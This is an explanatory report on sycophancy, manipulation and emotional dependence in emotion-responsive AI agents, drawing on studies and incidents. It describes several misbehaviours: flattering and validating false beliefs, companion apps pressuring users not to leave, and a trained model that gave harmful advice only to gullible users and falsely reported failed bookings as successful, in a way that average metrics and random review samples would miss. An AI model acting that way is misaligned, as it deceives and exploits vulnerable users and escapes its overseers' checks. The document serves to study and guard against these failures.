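This had already happened in a real product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

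OpenAI explained, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its training used signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that even a quality like being supportive can have unintended side effects, and that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

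The model reinforced anger and doubt, which is worrying for emotion-responsive agents because they can detect an emotion correctly and still use it to strengthen whatever the user already believes.

### Why kindness and agreement go together

One explanation is that models learn to associate warmth with agreement from human writing. People often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship, particularly when a friend is struggling. A model that learns to predict their writing will learn that gentle language and agreement tend to occur together, so strengthening one may strengthen the other. The results with system prompts fit this account, because those models became less accurate without any new training. The effect of sadness also fits, since people are most reluctant to correct a friend who is sad.

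Another explanation is that people reward agreement when they rate a model's answers. Cheng's participants did this, and ChatGPT's users seem to have done it too. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions, describes a loop in which training on people's preferences and evaluation with a single overall score both reward warmth, even when it replaces substance. Ratings can't directly explain Ibrahim's results, because the warm training used rewritten replies and no ratings. But ratings may have made the original models more agreeable, and the warm training may then have amplified that tendency.

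The third explanation concerns what happens inside the model. Sofroniew and colleagues, who found patterns for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, also examined its replies to people with implausible beliefs. The "loving" pattern was most active in the most accommodating parts of a reply, such as acknowledging the comfort someone finds in signs from a dead grandfather, and weaker where the reply gently disagreed.

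When the researchers strengthened "happy", "loving" or "calm", sycophancy increased. Suppressing them reduced it but made the model harsh.

One test message came from a person who believed their paintings predicted the future and was now afraid to paint disasters. Claude normally replied that people remember predictions that come true and forget those that don't, suggested a dated and witnessed test, and took the fear seriously. It told the person not to fear their "gift" when "loving" was strengthened, and rejected the belief more bluntly when "loving" was suppressed. When "calm" was suppressed, it swore, said the person was having a breakdown, and told them in capitals to see a psychiatrist.

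This is the most direct evidence that warmth can cause sycophancy, because the researchers changed the pattern and the behaviour changed too. It may also explain why sadness had such a strong effect in the *Nature* study. In Sofroniew and colleagues' examples, the "loving" pattern becomes active before the reply begins when a user says that everything is terrible. Nobody has yet shown that the same thing happens in Ibrahim's models, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

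These explanations are compatible: a model could learn the association from human writing, ratings could strengthen it, and the internal patterns could carry it into a reply. The association doesn't always hold, since Claude's normal answer to the painter was both considerate and correct. Suppressing warmth is a poor remedy because it produces a harsh agent.

### Remedies and their evidence

Settling the answer before adjusting the tone is the remedy with the best evidence on recent models. Isley and colleagues had Claude and Gemini write a reply and then revise it to be more receptive while keeping the original judgment. Both models became much more receptive, and their deference scores stayed near neutral, at 0.48 for Claude and 0.50 for Gemini.

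In an emotion-responsive agent, the first step could receive the message and the facts of the case without the emotion readout. The second step would receive the readout and adjust the wording, length and order. A check should follow, because rewriting can change the verdict. When GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote human comments from the forum, the verdict changed in 2.1% of cases.

The extra step also takes time, which users notice most in speech. The first step must still receive any signs of danger, since they can change the right answer.

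Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models to disagree kindly, using examples of "warm but honest" replies such as those of skilled therapists, but they haven't tested this. The closest approach that has been tested is Shi's matched-tone training, which raised the share of answers in which Llama resisted the user's opinion, but only from 3.7% to 9.6%.

**A team could also train a model with a reward that combines empathy and accuracy.** The evidence so far covers only training without the accuracy part. When Shi and colleagues trained one small model mainly to increase its empathy score, its empathy rose but its factual recall and honesty fell. They ran this experiment once, and they recommend the combined reward as future work.

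**Factual tests should include emotional messages.** Ordinary tests would have missed most of what Ibrahim's team found, because test questions rarely come from someone who is sad and mistaken. Shi and colleagues built a test set called EmoFact by adding sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks before or after 1,664 questions, which produced 13,312 versions.

The results were more mixed than the *Nature* study would suggest. Emotional remarks made models more honest on MASK in all six tested configurations but less accurate in medical reasoning in five of them. The untrained Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes answered a medical question with crisis-support resources. A test that looked only for flattery wouldn't detect this kind of failure.

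The position of the emotional remark also mattered. One version of Llama scored 6.9 points lower in mathematics when the remark came after the question, compared with 3.1 points lower when it came before. A DeepSeek model's score changed by at most 3 points either way. Designers can put the emotion readout before or after the message, so both are worth trying.

A useful test needs enough questions to detect a rise in the error rate. With 100 questions and an error rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points in either direction, so a 7-point rise could easily go unnoticed. With 500 questions, the margin falls to about 3.5 points. The team should ask each question in a neutral and a sad version, with and without a false belief, and with the emotion readout on and off.

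The scoring also has to separate kindness from agreement. Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite blunt human comments to be more receptive while keeping the verdict that the user was in the wrong. The rewrites scored much higher on common measures of "social sycophancy". Yet 200 participants rated them 1.5 points better on a seven-point scale and thought the user would be more likely to listen, even when they themselves thought the user was in the wrong. Training a model against such a measure may make it less tactful without making it less likely to agree. Cheng's main measure is less open to this objection because it counts explicit approval of what the user did.

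### A reply to a sad user with a false medical belief

Suppose a user writes, "I've been so low since Mum's heart attack. I've told her to cough hard if it happens again, because that stops it. How long should she keep it up?" The emotion readout is "sad", with a probability of 80%.

The user asks the question as if the false belief were true, so a model could reinforce the belief without stating it. For example, a loving reply that praises the user's devotion and suggests that her mother cough steadily until she feels better could delay an ambulance.

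The agent should first work out the answer without the readout: coughing doesn't stop a heart attack, and the mother or someone with her should call the emergency number at once. Only then should it consider how to tell someone who is sad. The result might be:

"I'd tell her not to rely on coughing, because it doesn't stop a heart attack. If she has symptoms again, one of you should call an ambulance straight away. It makes sense that you wanted to give her something she could do, and a card by the phone with her warning signs and the emergency number would do that. I can help you write it. This sounds like a hard time for you as well. Do you have someone to talk to?"

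The correction comes first because a mistake here could be fatal. The reply validates the user's reasonable wish to protect her mother, but not her belief about coughing. It then gives her a better way to act on that wish. The final question responds to her sadness and points her towards other people.

Some phrases can undo a correction. "You may be right that coughing helps, but it's also good to call a doctor" suggests that both are reasonable options. "I understand why you believe that" is misleading unless a plain denial follows. A simple check is to remove every sympathetic sentence and see whether the rest still says that coughing doesn't work.

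When a mistake is less urgent, the agent can acknowledge the user's feelings before correcting it. If the same user believed that cold weather had caused the heart attack, the agent could say something kind before discussing the evidence.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers now publish rules about honesty and sycophancy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version already included the rules "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic". The GPT-4o update broke the second rule two months later, so a written rule evidently isn't enough if training rewards something else.

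OpenAI later added guidance that closely fits the reply above. In an announcement quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, OpenAI's Jason Wolfe says that when a user shows possible signs of delusion or mania, models should acknowledge feelings without reinforcing harmful or ungrounded beliefs. Under a new section, models should also avoid patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. That section is at root level, the highest in the document, so neither developers nor users can override it. The rules against lying and sycophancy were at user level in the February version, so they were less protected.

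Ibrahim and colleagues cite Anthropic as also wanting Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users. Anthropic's published test for sycophancy is more specific than OpenAI's short rule. The blogger Simon Willison quotes its description of an automatic classifier that checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. Claude failed in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, where people's feelings and beliefs are hard to separate. Anthropic was testing its own model, but a company has little reason to exaggerate such failures.

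Sofroniew and colleagues give an example of how such training can change a model's replies. A user told the model that it was the only one who really listened and that they no longer needed their family's opinions. Before the final stages of training, the model replied that it was honoured by the user's trust and hoped to maintain their "special connection", though it also expressed concern. The finished model called the isolation a warning sign.

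A designer who builds on one of these models can't assume that the company's rules will carry over. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids customisation in the company's own products from overriding any rule above the lowest level, but only encourages outside developers to keep to this limit. An instruction such as "always make the user feel supported" could therefore make the model less honest without breaking this part of the document. A safer instruction would be "Be kind in how you put things, and don't change a fact or a judgment to make the user feel better."

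## When emotional responsiveness becomes manipulation or dependence

An agent can tell the truth and still use its reading of the user's emotions against them. Manipulation influences a person by exploiting their feelings or weaknesses instead of giving reasons they could accept. Emotional dependence is relying on an agent for emotional needs so much that it harms the user's life or other relationships. An agent can foster dependence without manipulating anyone, by being pleasant and always available.

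### Three tests for one readout

Suppose the user with the lost form has submitted it late in the evening and says, "That's everything. Goodnight." The readout is "lonely" with 70% probability. The agent could say goodnight more kindly than usual. It could suggest calling the sister the user mentioned earlier, who might like to hear that the form is done. It could also say, "Don't go yet. I'll miss you."

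A designer can test each reply by asking whose goal it serves, whether it would still work if the agent explained it, and whether it exploits a weakness the system has detected.

| | Kinder goodnight | Suggestion to call the sister | Plea to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose goal does it serve? | The user's | The user's | The company's, if it earns money from longer use |
| Would it work if explained? | Yes: "You sounded a bit low" doesn't spoil it | Yes: the user can judge whether calling is a good idea | No: "Lonely people find this hard to refuse" would ruin it |
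| Does it exploit the loneliness? | No, it asks for nothing | No, it may relieve the loneliness | Yes, it works best on the loneliest users |

The plea is wrong because the agent uses the user's loneliness to persuade them to stay, without making them any better off. The agent also claims a feeling it has no grounds to claim. Responding to a vulnerable feeling isn't wrong in itself, since all three replies depend on the same readout.

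The tests apply to the reply and its purpose together. A company that gets paid for new sign-ups could easily turn "call your sister" into "invite your sister to the app". A company and its users often want the same thing, so the question about goals is most useful when their goals conflict. For example, one can ask whether the company would keep the kinder goodnight if it led people to use the product less.

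No single test is enough. Explaining a joke ruins it, although the joke may be harmless. A very lonely user might accept the plea even after hearing the reason for it, because any company seems better than none, but the plea would still exploit that user's loneliness.

### Rewarding the signal instead of the benefit

An agent can learn to make such pleas even if nobody writes one for it. Reinforcement learning gives a model numerical rewards and makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. If the reward is based on the user's mood, approval or time spent, the model learns whatever raises it. Helping the user often raises the reward, but so can flattery, distraction or making it awkward to leave.

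Errors in reading emotion add to the problem. The face reader in the robot study by Dragut and colleagues probably mistook concentration for anger. With a reader that makes this mistake, an agent rewarded for reducing angry expressions could learn to interrupt people whenever they concentrate.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, used emotion as the reward, though the emotion was simulated. The team, at the Chinese company Tencent, had one language model play a user with a personality, a problem, a goal and a hidden intention. After every reply, this simulator updated an emotion score between 0 and 100 and gave its reasons. The reward for a whole conversation was the final score, e_T, divided by its maximum:

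r = e_T / 100

Qwen2.5-7B, the model being trained, had instructions to improve its friend's mood or make their relationship closer, so closeness counted as success whether or not it helped the friend.

The model's average score on an emotional-support test rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 that Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored. The model praised users and expressed empathy far more often, but still rarely gave advice. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. Some evidence supports their interpretation, since the higher scores didn't depend on longer replies. The model's rare advice also began to raise the simulated user's mood instead of lowering it, so the model seems to have learned when advice is welcome.

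However, the experiment can't show whether the model learned to help users or only to please the simulator. The rewards are "verifiable" only in the sense that each score follows from the simulator's stated reasoning. They don't measure whether a person felt better. The training rewards and the test scores also came from the same kind of simulator, run by default on the same language model. The paper's category of "deep empathy" includes stories from the supporter's own life, which a language model can only invent. None of this is manipulation, but a company using the method would need separate evidence that its users were better off.

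Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model learns when some users reward harmful replies. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been safety-trained, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drugs or theft. In another, users asked an assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it.

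When every simulated user gave feedback that the model could exploit, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use, and the booking assistant said that failed bookings had succeeded. The researchers then had only 2% of the therapy users reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% and advise everyone else properly. It could identify the 2% from descriptions of users' characters, some of which implied that the user was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Removing the hints of gullibility didn't stop the model from treating the two groups differently.

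A calculation with invented figures shows why such targeting pays. Suppose 98% of users approve of 70% of honest replies and 40% of flattering ones, while the other 2% approve of 30% of honest replies and 90% of flattering ones. Average approval is then:

honest replies to everyone: 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.692

flattery for everyone: 0.98 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.410

flattery for the 2% only: 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.704

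Flattering only the users who respond to it scores highest, so training favours it. But it raises average approval by only about one percentage point, so a team watching that average would hardly notice. The model needs only some sign that distinguishes these users from the rest. Williams and colleagues didn't test emotion readouts, but a label such as "lonely" could easily be that sign.

The remedies they tried only partly worked. Safety examples made little difference, even at up to 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips instead. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

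The study did not involve real users, and the team chose settings where it expected problems. The largest model it tested, with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. Ratings from real users have contributed to milder problems, as in the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

The interests of a user and a company can diverge sharply when the user wants to leave a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users often say goodbye first. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, the share that included a goodbye ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and it was higher among longer conversations.

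The researchers then tested six companion apps, with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Two people judged whether the companion's reply was manipulative. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, with rates of 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

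The most common tactic, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The companion also implied that it would suffer (21%), pressed for an answer (20%), hinted at something the user would miss (16%), described holding the user back (13%) and ignored the goodbye (3%). Some replies used more than one tactic.

The total depends on a broad definition of manipulation, which includes things friends also say, such as "You're leaving already?" Counting only the replies about suffering and restraint would reduce the total to at most 13% of all replies from the five apps, which is still high after such a short conversation. The study can't show whether the companies intended these tactics. They could also have come from the models' training or, on platforms where users create the characters, from how those users wrote them.

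To measure the effects, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to their own companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, set in a fictional app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further time (seconds) | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
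|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues found that every manipulative reply to a user's goodbye kept people in the conversation longer than a neutral reply did. They report up to 14 times more engagement, but this ratio exaggerates the effect because people who received the neutral reply wrote almost nothing. The most effective reply kept people about 80 seconds longer.

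Curiosity helped explain why the hint worked, and anger explained some of the extra messages. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written again after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the person was being polite, which gave the companion another chance to keep them. In another experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

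The researchers didn't measure trust directly. The closest measures were people's intention to stop using the app and their willingness to warn others about it. Needy, demanding or coercive replies raised both. The hint raised neither, even though people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that relied on complaints and cancellations to decide which tactics to remove would therefore keep the hint, which was the most effective.

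The explanation test does catch the hint, because the hint would stop working if the agent added, "I said that to keep you here." An agent can still say something similar, such as "Before you go, the form needs your signature," when the form really does need it and the signature matters to the user.

### What month-long trials found

A manipulative reply to a user's goodbye can work within seconds, but dependence takes longer to develop. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

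After adjustment for time spent, voice users ended the month slightly less lonely than text users, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. They were also less emotionally dependent, by 0.07 points with the neutral voice and 0.11 with the expressive one, on a scale from 1 to 5. However, the adjustment weakens the randomized comparison, because the voice itself influenced how much time people spent. They used the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4.

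In a month-long trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less with other people. This is a correlation, because the trial didn't assign anyone to heavy use. A breakup during the trial, for example, might have made someone lonelier and also led them to talk to ChatGPT more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain the fall.

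*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about design because the researchers varied how strongly the agent sought a relationship. The team, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, identified a pattern of internal activity in the language model Llama-3.1-70B that made the model joke, claim emotions and experiences, and reveal more about "itself" over time. They added or subtracted this pattern to make five versions, from cold and formal to very intimate. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

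In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People didn't rate the relationship-seeking versions as more helpful, but these versions made them about 6 points sadder when the conversations ended and raised their intention to seek AI companionship by nearly 6 points. Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute these differences to the design.

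Moderate relationship-seeking had the largest effects, while the most intimate version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from unaltered Llama to that moderate level.

The relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood by about 2.5 points immediately after a conversation, but this benefit faded. After a month, emotional health was the same as with the relationship-avoiding versions (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05). Social health, which included loneliness, was also about the same (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals rule out a large average benefit or harm from the agent's style, but a few people could still have been seriously harmed.

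People assigned to emotional conversations ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to political ones (by 0.06 standard deviations). Kirk and colleagues also studied 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once. Compared with them, people who discussed politics for a month improved, while those who discussed their feelings did about the same. Emotional conversations may therefore have taken time from something more useful without doing harm, but the team hadn't assigned people randomly between the two studies.

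Over the month, 23% of people came to like the agent less while becoming sadder about parting from it. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign that dependence is forming. They estimate that relationship-seeking by the agent produced one extra case of it for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. But the pattern is based on ratings, not a diagnosis, and sadness about parting rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose daily access.

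### Relief from loneliness and signs of distress

Some people feel less lonely after using a companion. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) cites experimental evidence that companions reduce loneliness. According to De Freitas and colleagues, 314 people in that research talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, and feeling heard explained why they felt less lonely. Nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot in a New York pilot programme, which reported a decline in loneliness (Fortune, 2026). Unless the programme also followed similar people without a chatbot, it can't show how much of the decline the chatbot caused.

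These results are compatible with Kirk's, because a conversation can make someone feel better that evening without changing how lonely they are a month later. Kirk's participants also came from the general population, and people who are already very lonely may have more to gain. Designers can reasonably offer a companion for short-term relief, but this evidence doesn't justify advertising it as a lasting cure.

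Research over longer periods has found more troubling associations. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, analysed the Reddit posts of 1,984 Replika users from the year before and the year after each first posted in a Replika forum. The Finnish university that led the research publicised it in April 2026, in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. The researchers compared these users with people who had posted in similar ways but used other chatbots, voice assistants or neither. They estimated the effect as:

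(change among Replika users) − (change among comparison users)

Relative to the comparison groups, the share of Replika users' posts that a classifier labelled as lonely rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points, and the share with language suggesting suicidal thoughts rose by 0.61 to 1.39 points, depending on the group. Lonely language hardly changed among Replika users but fell in the comparison groups, so Replika users may have missed an improvement without becoming lonelier. Suicidal language rose among Replika users and fell in the comparison groups.

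The comparison controls for fixed differences between people, but not for changes that happened just as they joined the forum, such as a bereavement or a break-up. Events at Replika could also have affected the posts. When the company removed erotic role-play from the app in early 2023, many users reacted with something like grief. A classifier that recognises distressed language also doesn't diagnose depression or loneliness.

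The researchers also interviewed 18 users of companion apps, who described benefits such as comfort, a safe place to talk, and practice for social situations, but also over-reliance and withdrawal. The same person could experience both benefits and harms.

Loneliness may also lead people to chatbots. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months, and the results differed between two measures of loneliness. When the researchers used a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use didn't significantly predict a change, but feeling less connected predicted more use later.

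*AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (ICT&Health, 2026) describes a Stanford study of 1,131 Character.AI users, which suggests that companions may reinforce loneliness in people with few social contacts. That is plausible, but a survey of existing users can't show whether the loneliness or the companion use came first.

Evidence of addiction is weaker still. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed accounts by people who described themselves as addicted. The three types they identified were escapist role-play, attachment to a companion and endless searching for information, so emotional warmth can't be the only cause. These self-reports deserve to be taken seriously, but they can't show how common the problem is. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) notes that AI addiction isn't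 yet a clinical diagnosis.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that questionnaires on "AI dependence" may also fail to separate emotional dependence from practical dependence. Someone who would struggle to write code without a chatbot isn't necessarily attached to it. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) rated 16 of 22 empirical studies as weaker evidence and the other six as moderate. One person selected and rated all the studies, so another reviewer might divide them differently.

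### Safeguards

**Detected emotion should stay out of the reward.** An agent can use the emotion readout to choose its wording without being rewarded when the readout improves. Its reward can depend on correct answers, completed tasks and whether users still think a week later that it helped. A team that does reward emotion should never reward it alone. Once an agent learns to produce happy readouts, the team also can't rely on them to detect problems.

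**An agent should let people leave.** When a user says goodbye, it should reply briefly, without asking a question, starting a new topic or claiming to be sad. It should mention unfinished business only when the user would want to know, but still respond to signs of danger. China already requires companion services to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, but most services elsewhere will have to set this rule for themselves.

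An agent can end a conversation kindly without prolonging it, for example by saying "Goodnight. The form is in, and you don't need to do anything else." In Kirk's study, 15.8% of people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

Companies also end relationships when they change or withdraw a product. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* examined whether such a change can cause mourning and worsen mental health. The question is pressing in China, where Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao have suspended customised features such as virtual romantic partners, 杨 reports. Users need advance notice, a copy of their conversations and, if possible, a gradual change.

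Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could become more emotionally distant as someone uses it more, and encourage that person to see other people. The encouragement is sensible, but nobody has tested whether becoming more distant helps. In their trial, heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than heavy users of text. A safer first step would be for the chatbot to stay friendly but give users fewer reasons to keep talking.

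**Outcomes should be measured over weeks.** A company that compared Kirk's versions after one conversation would have chosen a relationship-seeking one for its 11-point lead and missed its fading appeal, users' growing sadness about parting and the lack of any lasting benefit. A better test would randomly turn the emotion readout on for some users and off for others for at least a month. The company could then compare the two groups' loneliness, time with other people and how upset they would be to lose access. Longer use should count as a success only if these results are also good.

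To check what the readout changes, a team can send the agent the same conversation with the readout set to "lonely", set to "neutral" and left out, repeating each version several times because the replies vary. If the lonely version produces more questions after a goodbye, more claims of affection or more offers of paid features than the other two, the readout is the cause. The team can then apply the three tests to those replies.

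Reviewers should also read real conversations, but a random sample can easily miss targeted manipulation. Suppose an agent manipulates 2% of its users in half of their conversations and nobody else, and all users talk to it equally often. Then 1% of all conversations contain manipulation, and the chance that a random sample of 100 contains none is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The reviewers would have a 37% chance of finding nothing wrong, so they should read extra conversations from users whose readouts suggest loneliness or distress. Even if only 30% of those users belonged to the targeted group, 100 of these extra conversations would contain about 15 cases.
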